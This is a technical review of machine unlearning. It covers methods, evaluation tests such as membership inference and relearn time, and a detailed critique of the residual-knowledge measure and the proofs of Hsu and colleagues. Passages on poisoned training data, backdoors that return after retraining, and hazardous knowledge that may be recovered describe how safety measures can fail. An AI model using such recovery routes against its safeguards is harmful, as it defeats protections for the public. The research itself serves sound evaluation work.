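# What machine unlearning leaves behind: residual knowledge, renewed poisoning and recovery after brief retraining

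## What unlearning promises and how it is tested

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if chosen examples had never been part of its training data. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang proposed the idea in 2015. It is needed because deleting a record from a database does not change a model that has already learned from it. Traces of the record remain in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, mixed with those of everything else the model learned.

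A developer can always remove the influence of unwanted examples completely by training a new model without them. But this takes about as much computation as the original training, and it has to be repeated for each new removal request. Most researchers therefore look for methods that need less computation, but it is hard to know whether those methods have worked.

### Why data has to come out of a trained model

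Much of the pressure for machine unlearning is legal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their data erased. In their survey *Machine Unlearning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) interpret the duty to erase data as extending to its effect on trained models.

Security is another reason for unlearning. An attacker who can alter a small share of the training data can plant errors or hidden behaviours in the model. Once the developer has found the poisoned samples (the altered training examples), an ideal unlearning method would produce a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on them. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) use this standard in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*.

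A developer may also want a model to lose knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security as stand-ins for knowledge too sensitive to publish. Unlearning succeeds on this test if a language model answers these questions badly but still does well on general tests. It should protect better than training a model to refuse, because a user who gets past the refusals would still not get the knowledge.

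For deletion requests and poison, success is easy to define. There is a list of examples to remove, and the unlearned model should behave like one trained from scratch on everything else. Hazardous knowledge usually comes with no such list. Researchers who work with WMDP instead train on a collection of relevant papers and documents, as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still does, but the model may have learned the subject elsewhere. If a developer removed those documents from the training data and retrained the model, it might answer just as well from other sources. A model trained on data with the whole subject filtered out would be an imperfect reference, but someone would first have to decide what the subject includes.

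Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, think the field should change its vocabulary. They would keep "machine unlearning" for cases with a precisely specified list of examples and a comparison with retraining. Lowering WMDP scores would then count as suppressing a capability, a different goal with different tests. They accept the objection that in many deployments it is enough for the model not to answer, provided that exposure is the only risk and nobody claims that the data's influence is gone. In reply to the objection that retraining the largest models is impractical, they say a researcher can name a substitute for the retrained model or claim less. They also consider it a reasonable compromise to keep the broad term and add qualifiers, if each qualifier commits its user to a particular kind of evidence.

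The dispute about the word may never be settled. Either way, a low WMDP score shows only that a model answers badly on that test, not what it would have known if it had never been trained on certain data.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

The forget set is the set of training examples whose influence unlearning is meant to remove. The retain set is the rest of the training data. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

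Training involves chance, so retraining twice on the same data gives two somewhat different models. An unlearning method therefore has to be judged by comparing the probability distribution of models it might produce with the distribution that retraining might produce. In exact unlearning, the two distributions are identical. Retraining achieves this by definition, and research on exact methods mostly tries to make the retraining faster. Approximate unlearning changes the existing model directly and aims to produce a model close to the retrained one. It is only worth using if it takes much less compute than retraining, which is why Pawelczyk and colleagues allow each method they test at most a tenth of the original training compute.

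The most common way to say "close" comes from differential privacy, a mathematical framework that limits how much the result of a computation can reveal about any single person's data. Write U for the unlearned model and R for the retrained one. They are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set T of possible models,

Pr[U ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ T] + δ

Pr[R ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ T] + δ

For any property a model might have, the chance that unlearning produces a model with that property can differ from the chance under retraining by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. For example, if ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01, and 20% of retrained models would mislabel a particular photograph, then between roughly 17% and 23% of unlearned models would mislabel it. When ε and δ are both zero, the definition reduces to exact unlearning.

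Few methods for large networks have been proven to meet this bound. The proofs tend to assume that training has a single best solution, or settles into a single stable distribution of solutions. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) note in *The Unseen Threat* that this may limit their use for complex models. Some provable methods also need second derivatives of the training error, which are infeasible to compute for a large language model. Most methods in use are heuristics, so the evidence that they work comes from tests.

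### The methods that recur

Hsu and colleagues and Pawelczyk and colleagues both tested the first eight methods below. The last two belong to language models.

- Gradient descent (GD) continues ordinary training on the retain set. The reasoning is that removing a few examples moves the best parameters only slightly, so a few more steps should reach the new optimum.
- Noisy gradient descent (NGD) does the same with random noise in every update, which under suitable assumptions also gives a formal guarantee.
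- Gradient ascent (GA) runs training in reverse on the forget set, so that each step raises the model's error there.
- NegGrad+ lowers the error on the retain set and raises it on the forget set at the same time.
- EU-k, short for "exact unlearning of the last k layers", resets the k layers nearest the output and trains them again on the retain set. The name promises too much, since the earlier layers keep whatever they had learned.
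- CF-k, named after "catastrophic forgetting", continues training those last k layers on the retain set without resetting them.
- SCRUB uses the original model as a teacher. A student model learns to match the teacher's outputs on the retain set and to depart from them on the forget set.
- Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) estimates which parameters matter far more to the forget set than to the remaining data, and shrinks them.
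- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) credits to the WMDP team, trains on a forget collection and a retain collection with a loss that acts on the model's internal activations. According to *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), it disturbs activations across a short run of layers.
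- Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of each forgotten answer relative to the original model, with a pressure that fades once the answer has become unlikely.

GD, NGD, EU-k and CF-k do not use the forget set. They rely on its influence fading as the model trains on other data.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that a language model under plain gradient ascent soon produces gibberish, and proposed NPO as a repair. Gradient ascent minimises log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the forgotten answer. Because log p has no lower limit, the method keeps pushing p down on examples that the model has already forgotten. NPO instead minimises (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where p₀ is the original model's probability for the same answer and β is a positive setting. This expression flattens out as p approaches zero,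 so the updates shrink towards zero. As β approaches zero, NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

### What the usual tests can and cannot show

The simplest test is to run the unlearned model on the forget set and count its mistakes. This test is also the easiest to misread, as ordinary photographs show.

Hsu and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. They took 2,000 training images, half of those in one class, as the forget set and trained a model from scratch on the remaining images. This retrained model still labelled about 90.5% of the forget set correctly. This is expected, because the model had learned what the class looks like from the other half and recognised the missing images as it would any new ones.

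The table gives some of their results, averaged over three runs. Relearn time and the "judged unseen" column are explained below.

| Model | Errors on forget set | Accuracy on test images | Forget images judged unseen | Relearn time (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 94.8% | 0.1% | – |
| Retrained | 9.5% | 93.3% | 22.5% | 17.3 |
| GD | 0.0% | 94.3% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| GA | 61.4% | 86.0% | 0.0% | 1.0 |
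| NegGrad+ | 14.0% | 92.0% | 18.2% | 1.0 |
| SCRUB | 12.5% | 92.7% | 7.1% | over 30 |
| SSD | 66.5% | 88.6% | 5.1% | 7.3 |

A model that had never seen the images in the forget set would get fewer than a tenth of them wrong. SSD gets two thirds wrong, the most of the methods compared, but this doesn't make it the most successful at unlearning. SSD and GA have made the model worse at recognizing the whole class, and their accuracy on new images has dropped as well.

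The right error rate also depends on what is in the forget set. Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that if the forget set is an entire class, a retrained model should fail on it. If it consists of examples that the original model already got wrong, nobody can predict how a retrained model would do. An unlearned model's error rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the measured error rate of a retrained model.

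Language models can be made to fail on purpose even more easily, because a model that refuses every question about the forgotten material reproduces none of it. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer who trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and now has to remove them. The model could refuse every problem in that dataset and still keep all the general mathematical skill it gained from the traces.

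Membership inference is meant to test more directly for the data's influence. An auditor guesses from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training data. In the simplest version, the auditor guesses "yes" whenever the model's loss on the example, a measure of how wrong its output is, falls below a threshold. After exact unlearning, the auditor should guess "yes" no more often for forgotten examples than for examples that were never in the training data.

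Hsu and colleagues used a variant in which they trained a classifier to tell retained images from test images by the probability that the model gives to the correct label, then applied it to the forgotten images. It classified only 22.5% of them as unseen for the retrained model, which had seen none of them. An unlearned model that scored 100% would therefore differ from the reference. In the GA row, the model mislabels most of the forgotten images, yet the classifier identifies all of them as training images, so the two tests disagree about whether the model has forgotten them. Pawelczyk and colleagues add that the common loss-based version misses poison that remains after unlearning.

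Relearn time is the number of training epochs (full passes through the training data) that an unlearned model needs to regain roughly its original loss on the forget set. Hsu and colleagues set the threshold at within 5% of the original model's loss. NegGrad+ does much worse on this measure than in the other columns. Its error rate and membership score are both fairly near those of the retrained model, but it regains the original loss in a single epoch, against about 17 for the retrained model. The latter figure is rough, with a standard deviation of nearly 7 epochs over three runs, but the gap is too wide for noise to explain. SCRUB takes longer than the retrained model, probably because unlearning has left some obstacle to learning the images, since a model cannot have forgotten them more thoroughly than one that never saw them.

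### Changing the input, adding poison, training briefly

Relearn time is the only one of the usual tests that alters the model rather than evaluating it as it is. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 187 works, call forgetting "shallow" when it holds in the model's current state but fails after small changes to its parameters. Yoon and colleagues also call for recovery tests and direct measurements of a poison's effect, with the retrained model as the baseline. Tests that go further change the input, introduce poison, or train the model a little more. For each of these, evaluators need to establish separately how a model that never saw the data would behave.

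A tester can slightly alter a forgotten image or reword a question about forgotten text. The retrained model will get some of these variants right from general knowledge, as it did with most of the CIFAR-10 images. An unlearned model should get about as many right. If it gets more right, it has retained something specific to the forgotten examples.

Tests of unlearning use poisoned data in two ways. The forget set may itself consist of poisoned samples, in which case the unlearned model should be as free of the attack's effects as a model trained only on the clean data. Alternatively, the tester takes a model from which someone has removed a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and trains it on a few poisoned samples. The backdoor's return proves little by itself, because a model that was never poisoned would also learn it from enough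 samples. The cleaned model should need about as many samples as a model that never had the backdoor, and if it needs far fewer, the removal left some trace of the backdoor behind.

Tests that use brief retraining need the same care, because any capable model will learn the forget set if it is shown it again. A model retrained without the forget set provides the comparison. If it is then shown part of the forget set, it will learn that part and perhaps whatever can be inferred from it. If it is shown unrelated text, it should learn nothing about the forget set. Recovery therefore means that the unlearned model regains more than the retrained model learns from identical training. For hazardous knowledge, there is often no retrained model to compare against. The best substitutes Yoon and colleagues can offer are a smaller retraining study or a checkpoint saved before the data was introduced.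 Without either, a researcher cannot easily tell whether the unlearned model remembered the knowledge or learned it quickly.

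## Measuring what a model still recognises near forgotten images

An unlearned model may mislabel a forgotten photograph but label it correctly once someone adds a little noise. In the short workshop paper *Are We Really Unlearning?*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2025) named this effect residual knowledge. In the full study, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later that year, Hsu and colleagues defined a measure of residual knowledge and applied it to eleven existing unlearning methods. They worry, for example, that a payment system that recognises faces or palms might still accept a slightly altered image of a customer who has withdrawn from it.

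### A ratio of two counts

Because a retrained model also recognises many of the forgotten images, Hsu and colleagues divide the number of changed copies that the unlearned model labels correctly by the retrained model's number. Let x be a forgotten image with the correct label y, and let x′ be a randomly changed copy of x within the perturbation radius τ, the largest change that the test allows. If m is the unlearned model and a is the retrained one, the residual knowledge around x is

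r(x, y) = Pr[m(x′) = y] / Pr[a(x′) = y]

Both models are fixed, so the probabilities come from the random choice of copy. Nobody can test every possible copy, so the tester gives both models the same random sample and estimates the ratio from the results, a method called Monte Carlo estimation. If the unlearned model labels 60 of 100 copies correctly and the retrained model labels 40 correctly, the estimated ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. The figure for a whole forget set is the average of its images' ratios.

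A ratio above 1 is worrying because the unlearned model recognises more of the copies than the retrained model does. At a ratio of 1, the two models recognise equally many. Hsu and colleagues consider a ratio below 1 more tolerable, because the unlearned model has lost the ability to recognise the image. That is fair if recognition is the only concern, but a ratio far below 1 still means that the unlearned model differs from the retrained one.

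### What the experiments found

Hsu and colleagues tried to make classifiers forget half of one class in each of three image collections. Small CIFAR-5 has 200 training images in each of five CIFAR-10 classes, so its forget set is 100 images. The forget set for the full CIFAR-10 is the same 2,000 images as before. ImageNet-100 has 100 classes of larger photographs, with 1,300 images in each. They used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, for the two CIFAR collections and the 50-layer ResNet-50 for ImageNet-100.

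They made 100 copies of each forgotten image, adding a separate random amount of Gaussian noise to every colour value of every pixel. In these experiments τ is the standard deviation of the noise, not a strict limit on the change. It ranged from 0 to about 0.031, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the total distance between an image and its copy is typically about 55 times τ, though the noise is still hard to see.

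The original model had trained on the forget set, so its average ratio should be above 1 if the measure works, and it was throughout. On small CIFAR-5, the ratio also stayed above 1 for NTK (neural tangent kernel), a method that treats the network as if it were linear in its parameters and calculates in one step the values they would have had without the forget set. NTK had done well on the usual tests, getting 7.0% of the forget set wrong, against 8.3% for the retrained model.

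On CIFAR-10, GD and CF-k, which do not use the forget set, had ratios nearly as high as the original model's. GA and SSD had forgotten too much, as their high error rates suggested, and had ratios below 1 even without noise. On ImageNet-100, SSD got 90% of the forget set wrong, compared with 13% for the retrained model. NGD, NegGrad+, EU-k and SCRUB fell between these extremes.

An average can hide differences between images, so Hsu and colleagues also counted the images with a ratio above 1. At τ = 0.013, these made up 11% of the forget set for NTK on small CIFAR-5 and 8.5% (about 170 images) for NGD on CIFAR-10. At the strongest noise, the share rose to 48% for NTK and fell to 7% for NGD.

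The model's overall error rate changes how the NGD figure should be interpreted. The table gives the percentage of noisy copies that each CIFAR-10 model mislabelled. RURK is Hsu and colleagues' own method, described below.

| Noise (τ) | Original | Retrained | NGD | RURK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 10.2% | 13.6% | 11.1% |
| 0.0063 | 0.0% | 11.5% | 17.5% | 14.2% |
| 0.0125 | 0.6% | 14.8% | 50.1% | 23.3% |
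| 0.0188 | 3.5% | 18.3% | 74.2% | 36.3% |
| 0.0314 | 16.6% | 26.7% | 90.9% | 61.9% |

At the noise level where 8.5% of images had a ratio above 1, the NGD model misclassified half of all copies, more than three times the retrained model's rate, so overall it recognised much less than the retrained model did. Those 170 images are still a concern, because each person has a separate right to erasure, and the model's failures on other people's photographs don't help someone whose own is among the 170. But "more than 8% of images show residual knowledge" leaves out the much larger share of images that the NGD model recognised less often than the retrained model did.

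NGD's errors also rise so steeply that the model may have become bad at recognising noisy images of any kind. In that case, its low average ratio has little to do with forgetting. One could test this by calculating the same ratio for test images of the same class, which no model had trained on. Hsu and colleagues report the ratio only for the forget set.

The missing comparison also matters in the other direction. On ImageNet-100, they take GD's ratio as a sign that the model still holds forgotten information. GD labelled 93.7% of the unchanged forget set correctly, against 87.4% for the retrained model, but it also had a lead of about six points on ordinary test images, 74.4% to 68.4%, similar to its lead on the forget set. The comparison is rough because the test images cover all 100 classes and the forget set only one. Still, a model that is better at recognising photographs in general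 would label more of the forgotten ones correctly without remembering any of them.

The ranking of methods also depends on how the tester changes the image. Hsu and colleagues repeated the small CIFAR-5 test with changes calculated from the unlearned model's gradients. Under the strongest of these changes, the ratios for GD, NegGrad+ and several other methods were close to 1, while those for NTK, NGD and SCRUB remained above 1. Random noise is a mild test because, unlike the Unlearning Mapping Attack, it does not search for the most revealing altered copy.

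### RURK, a method that lowers the ratio

Hsu and colleagues propose a remedy called RURK, for "robust unlearning" against "residual knowledge". It continues training the original model with a loss made of two terms:

L = (average loss on the retain set) − λ · (average loss on changed copies of the forget set)

Training lowers L. The first term keeps the model accurate on the data it should retain. The second term is subtracted, so L falls as the model gets worse at the changed copies, and λ sets the weight of this term.

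The copies that matter most are those that the model still labels correctly. In the full version of the method, RURK looks for them by searching within the radius τ for copies on which the model's loss is lowest. Such a search at every training step is expensive, so for their main results Hsu and colleagues skip it and use one random noisy copy of each image, whether or not the model recognises it. A training step then goes as follows:

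1. Take a batch of retained images and calculate the model's loss on them.
2. Take a batch of forgotten images and calculate the loss on them unchanged.
3. Add noise with τ = 0.03 to each forgotten image and calculate the loss on the noisy copies, still using the correct label.
4. Multiply the losses from steps 2 and 3 by their own weights, subtract both from the loss in step 1, and adjust the parameters to lower the result.

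The procedure thus splits the second term in two. On CIFAR-10, unchanged forgotten images have a weight of 0.03 and noisy copies a weight of 0.00045, about 67 times smaller. Without the noisy copies, RURK would be a form of NegGrad+. Hsu and colleagues attribute RURK's lower ratio to the noisy copies. But their version of NegGrad+ also gave the forget set a weight of only 0.001 and trained for one epoch instead of two, so any of these differences could explain the result.

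The experiment on small CIFAR-5 gives better evidence, because both parts had the same weight and only the noise varied. With no noise the model still got every forgotten image right, and with τ = 0.03 it got 5.7% wrong, so the noise did have some effect in that setting.

RURK can only lower the ratio. The denominator depends on the retrained model, which a developer doesn't have, so RURK reduces the numerator, the unlearned model's chance of being right. The loss has no stopping point at a ratio of 1, so only the retain-set term, the weights and the short training time limit the reduction.

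The CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs, show how far it goes:

| Measure | Retrained | RURK | NegGrad+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on forget set | 9.47% | 14.63% | 14.00% |
| Accuracy on test images | 93.30% | 92.60% | 92.02% |
| Forget images judged unseen | 22.50% | 18.20% | 18.18% |
| Relearn time (epochs) | 17.33 | over 30 | 1.00 |

RURK has the smallest average gap from the retrained model of any method across Hsu and colleagues' four accuracy scores, at 2.65 points. NegGrad+ is 2.71 points away, but that difference is too small to mean much because RURK's forget-set error alone varied by about two points between runs. RURK makes 1.5 times as many errors on the forget set as the retrained model. Like SCRUB, it takes longer to relearn the forgotten images than the retrained model takes to learn them, so it has probably made them harder to learn than new ones. At the strongest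 noise in the earlier table, RURK mislabels 62% of the copies, compared with 27% for the retrained model.

RURK is also sensitive to its settings. On small CIFAR-5, where the retrained model gets 8.3% of the forget set wrong, raising λ from 0.03 to 0.04 increased RURK's error from 5.7% to 13.3%, and at 0.10 it reached 77%. Hsu and colleagues could tell which setting came closest to the retrained model because they had trained one for comparison, but a developer without one would have to guess.

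Part of the problem may be that RURK lowers recognition of every forgotten image. In *PeriUn*, Yoo, Han and colleagues (2026) examined which predictions change when a model is retrained without a random 3,000 images. Most of the changes were in images the original model had been least confident about, those near the boundary between two classes. The retrained model still recognised typical images. Yoo and colleagues therefore apply existing unlearning methods only to the least confident part of the forget set. In one test, on the TinyImageNet collection, this scored 22 points higher than the best rival on a 100-point measure of how closely a model's accuracy matches the retrained model's. They did not measure residual knowledge, but their finding suggests that an unlearning method should lower recognition of only some forgotten images.

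### Equal counts on different copies

The ratio can be 1 even when the unlearned and retrained models differ, although Hsu and colleagues write that it can't. Suppose each model labels 40 of 100 copies correctly, with no overlap between the two sets of 40. The ratio is 1, but the models disagree on at least 80 copies. Both are wrong on the other 20, where they may also choose different labels.

Disagreement was in fact where Hsu and colleagues began. They offer a proof that some of it is inevitable near forgotten images, and they adopt the ratio as a more manageable stand-in. To connect the two, they derive limits on the share of copies that receive different labels. With r for the ratio and p for the retrained model's chance of being right, the limits are

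r · p · (1 − p) ≤ disagreement ≤ 1 − r · p²

Their conclusion that disagreement approaches zero as r approaches 1 doesn't follow. With r = 1 and p = 0.4, the formula allows any disagreement between 24% and 84%. The derivation also assumes that the two models' successes are independent, which they may not be when both models are tested on the same copies. Two identical models that each get 40% of the copies right never disagree, yet the lower limit would require them to disagree on 24%.

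On CIFAR-10 without noise, RURK labels 88.9% of the forget set correctly and the retrained model 89.8%, yet the two give different labels to 15.2% of the images. The original model, before any unlearning, differs from the retrained model on only 10.2%, and it stays closer to the retrained model than RURK does at every noise level tested. Hsu and colleagues correctly report that RURK has the lowest disagreement at small noise levels on small CIFAR-5, but this does not hold on CIFAR-10.

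This does not make the original model the better unlearned one. Without noise, it gets every forgotten image right, so all its disagreements with the retrained model are the worrying kind, where only the retrained model is wrong. Many of RURK's disagreements are on images that only the retrained model recognises. A plain disagreement rate mixes the two kinds, and in the ratio they can cancel out. It would be more informative to report the number of copies that only the unlearned model gets right separately from the number that only the retrained model gets right.

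### Small denominators

Averaging ratios also lets a single image dominate the result. Suppose a forget set has ten images, with 100 copies of each. On nine of them, the retrained model recognises every copy and the unlearned model recognises 50, a ratio of 0.5. On the tenth, the retrained model recognises 2 copies and the unlearned model 20, a ratio of 10. The average is 1.45, which would normally count as a warning, even though the unlearned model has recognised 470 copies in total and the retrained model 902. Dividing the totals would give 0.52.

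If the findings of Yoo and colleagues apply here, small denominators will be most common near the class boundaries, where a little noise can also change the label either model predicts. The images that most influence the average would then have the least stable ratios.

When the retrained model gets no copy right, the ratio is undefined, and the definition doesn't cover this case. The published figures suggest that such images were not counted. With no noise, every copy is the same as the image, so each model is right on all 100 or on none. NGD then gets 13.6% of the CIFAR-10 forget set wrong, the retrained model gets 10.2% wrong, and they disagree on 18.4%. This is possible only if NGD is right and the retrained model wrong on between 4.8% and 7.5% of the images. For NTK on small CIFAR-5, the same arithmetic gives six or seven images out of 100. Yet Hsu and colleagues report that, without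 noise, neither method has any images with a ratio above 1.

If the figures describe the same models, the count leaves out the clearest cases, in which the unlearned model recognises an image and the retrained model fails completely. The rise in the share as noise increases is then also harder to interpret, because some images may enter the count only when noise leads the retrained model to get a copy or two right by luck.

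The problem is worse when the forget set is an entire class. A model retrained without any images of aeroplanes never predicts "aeroplane", so every denominator is zero. Hsu and colleagues also plot residual knowledge for this case, so their curves must depend on a convention that is not in the definition.

### The missing second retrained model

Hsu and colleagues never compare two independently retrained models. They leave the retrained model out of their plots because its ratio is exactly 1, and in their appendix they report zero disagreement for it at every noise level, but both values follow from comparing the model with itself. A second model trained from scratch on the same retain set, with a different random starting point, would recognise somewhat different perturbed copies of the forgotten images.

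Neither retrained model has any advantage over the other, so for any given image the second is as likely to get more copies right as fewer. Leaving aside ties and zero denominators, about half of the images would have a ratio above 1 by chance alone. An image also counts however small the difference is, so 51 correct copies against 50 is enough.

Chance also raises the average. Suppose that retraining is equally likely to produce a model that recognises 40 of an image's copies and one that recognises 60. Pairing two such models gives four equally likely ratios: 1, 1, 1.5 and 0.67, which average 1.04. Even perfect unlearning would therefore have an expected average slightly above 1, and higher still where the denominators are small.

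Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, give some idea of how large the effect of chance might be. They trained pairs of ResNet-18 models on the same CIFAR-10 data with different random seeds and compared their answers on new images. The rate at which the two models disagreed was typically about 77% to 100% of the error rate of either one. If this holds for the forgotten images, which are new to any retrained model, two retrained models with an error rate of 10.2% would disagree on about 8% to 10% of them. The second model would be right and the first wrong in at most half of those cases, or 4% to 5% of all the forgotten images. The figure for NGD was 4.8% to 7.5%, so chance could account for most of it.

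This estimate is most reliable for images without noise, because noise increases disagreement. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that the condition that makes disagreement match error can fail as disagreement grows.

The error margins do not help to separate chance from residual knowledge. Hsu and colleagues give the NTK share as 11% plus or minus 3.13, which is exactly the sampling error for a proportion of 11% among 100 images. This margin accounts for the limited number of images but not for random variation between training runs. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) showed that this variation can be considerable. They trained 75 original models for each of several tasks and applied unlearning to every one. When the task was to forget a whole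 class, SSD's accuracy on the retained data had a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points across original models, compared with about 0.2 points for a method that gives the forgotten images random labels. A few runs may therefore be enough to evaluate one method but give badly misleading results for another.

The small CIFAR-5 results have a further weakness. Hsu and colleagues say in the main text that they trained both the original and the retrained model from scratch, but in the appendix they describe first training a network on the full CIFAR-10 and then adapting it to the small collection, with the same procedure for the retrained model. The appendix is probably accurate, since a test accuracy of 94.8% would be hard to reach from 900 retained images alone. If so, the retrained model had probably already been trained on the 100 images it was supposed to exclude. This would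 make it better at recognising the forgotten images and the ratio too low, so NTK may have left more residual knowledge than the figures suggest. The CIFAR-10 results do not have this problem.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, use a proper control. They used ten retrained models to measure how much retraining varies, and tested an eleventh as if it were an unlearned model. They studied the forgetting of whole classes and compared the networks' internal activations, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, instead of counting correct labels. On the forgotten class of CIFAR-10, the eleventh model's average similarity to the other ten was only 0.80. Models unlearned with SSD and SCRUB scored 0.60 and 0.52, although neither labelled any forgotten image correctly. Yong and colleagues report that a model differs from retraining only when it falls outside the range they find among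 pairs of retrained models.

Researchers could do the same for residual knowledge by calculating the ratio for every pair of ten retrained models and treating an unlearned model as suspect only if its ratio is higher than theirs. ResNet-18 is small enough that retraining it ten times is practical.

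## Whether formal guarantees cover the surroundings of a forgotten example

Hsu and colleagues argue that (ε, δ) guarantees, which compare distributions of models, do not naturally extend to slightly altered inputs. They offer two propositions to show that even a certified model will differ from a retrained one near forgotten images, but neither proof works. A certificate covers altered images as fully as the originals, but it does not guarantee that two particular models will agree.

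### What the guarantee promises about altered images

Suppose retraining is equally likely to produce a model that labels a certain noisy photograph "cat" and one that labels it "dog". Exact unlearning then has the same 50% chance of producing each, so an unlearned model and an independently retrained one will disagree about the photograph half the time, just as two retrained models would.

The guarantee covers, for example, whether a model labels at least 60 of 100 noisy copies correctly. More generally, applying the same procedure to both models gives results that are at least as hard to tell apart as the models were, a rule called post-processing. A search for altered images is one such procedure, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge before stating their first proposition.

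A certificate therefore limits residual knowledge too. Suppose one retrained model supplies the denominator of the ratio, and a second retrained model would have a 10% chance of an average ratio above 1.2. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, an unlearned model's chance is at most about 11%. If ε is 1, the limit rises to about 27%, so a weak certificate can allow a good deal of residual knowledge.

### Proposition 1: attacks on the two models

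Proposition 1 is about the altered copy of a fixed image that an attack finds. Let g(m) be the copy found by attacking the unlearned model m, and g(a) the copy found by attacking the retrained model a. The proposition assumes that the two distributions of models are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. It concludes that, with probability 2δ/(1 − e^−ε), every set S of images satisfies one of these inequalities:

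Pr[g(m) ∈ S] ≤ e^(−2ε) · Pr[g(a) ∈ S]

Pr[g(m) ∈ S] ≥ e^(2ε) · Pr[g(a) ∈ S]

Hsu and colleagues take this to mean that the altered copies are easier to tell apart than the models. The formal statement cannot be true as written, because if S contains every possible image, both probabilities are 1 and neither inequality holds for any ε above zero.

The mistake comes from the use of Lemma A.1 in the paper's appendix, which Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) had already proved in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*. The lemma shows that, for most single models, the probability under unlearning is within a factor of e^(2ε) of the probability under retraining. To bound the exceptions, the proof collects all the models whose probability under unlearning is more than e^(2ε) times their probability under retraining. By the guarantee, the collection's probability under unlearning is at most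 e^ε times its probability under retraining, plus δ. Both conditions can hold only if the collection has a low probability. The same argument works for models that are much more likely under retraining, and together the exceptions have a probability of at most 2δ/(1 − e^−ε).

Proposition 1 treats this upper limit as the actual probability of an exception. But the limit allows that probability to be zero, just as a factory's promise that at most 1% of its light bulbs are faulty allows for none being faulty. The error may have arisen because the inequality sign is reversed in the last line of the lemma's proof in the appendix.

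Two identical distributions satisfy the guarantee for every ε and δ, and no model is ever an exception, yet the proposition gives exceptions a positive probability. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that probability is 2.1, which is impossible, although 2.1 would be a valid but useless upper limit.

The proof also goes wrong when it moves from models to images. An attack may find the same copy against many different models, and the differences between single models can cancel out when their probabilities are added. The change from ε to 2ε comes from comparing single models instead of sets of models, not from the attacks.

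### The isoperimetric inequality

The second proposition relies on a fact about high-dimensional geometry. On a sphere of radius 1 in three-dimensional space, one half of the surface and the points within 0.03 of it together cover about 51.5% of the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, they cover at least 84%.

The reason is that the squares of a point's 3,072 coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 0.018 in size. If a flat cut divides the sphere in half, most points are therefore very close to the cut. The isoperimetric inequality implies that any region covering at least half the surface will, when expanded by a given distance, cover at least as much of it as a half sphere expanded by the same distance.

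In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues used this inequality to study small changes that make a classifier mislabel an image. If a classifier assigns a class to at most half of the sphere, the other labels cover at least half, so most points of that class are close to a point with a different label. Hsu and colleagues adapt the proof, replacing "a point with a different label" with "a point where the two models disagree".

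### Proposition 2: disagreement near an image

Proposition 2 makes the following assumptions:

- Every image is a point on the unit sphere in d dimensions.
- The unlearned and retrained models satisfy (ε, δ)-indistinguishability.
- The two models agree on at most half of the sphere's surface.

It concludes that the models disagree at an image x, or at some point within a distance τ of it, with a probability of at least

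[2δ / (1 − e^−ε)] · {1 − O[√(π/8) · exp(−2ε − (d − 1)τ²/2)]}

where O hides an unspecified constant. The distance can be the ordinary Euclidean one or the largest change to any single coordinate.

The result depends mostly on the last assumption, which means that the models already disagree on at least half of all possible points. Hsu and colleagues say that this is easily satisfied when there are more than two classes. That is true of the condition in the original theorem, since at most one class can cover more than half of the sphere. It isn't true of agreement between models, because two identical ten-class models agree everywhere. Separately trained models might disagree on half of the sphere, where most points look nothing like a photograph, but someone would have to measure this.

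The proof in the appendix goes as follows:

1. By assumption, the region of disagreement covers at least half of the sphere.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the points within τ of that region cover at least 1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)τ²/2) of the surface.
3. The chance of drawing an image from the small remaining region is at most its area times the highest probability, over all images, that the two models agree.
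4. With probability 2δ/(1 − e^−ε), that highest probability is of order e^(−2ε).
5. Multiplying these quantities gives the bound.

The first two steps are correct. They give the 84% for τ = 0.03, and they do not use ε or δ at all.

Step 3 replaces a factor that the original proof needs with the probability that two models agree. Shafahi and colleagues multiply the area by a measure of how densely the images of a class can cluster, because real photographs are not spread evenly over the sphere and could all lie in a region with very little area. The probability of agreement does not measure this density. Without the density factor, the result applies only to points drawn evenly from the whole sphere, nearly all of which would look like random noise.

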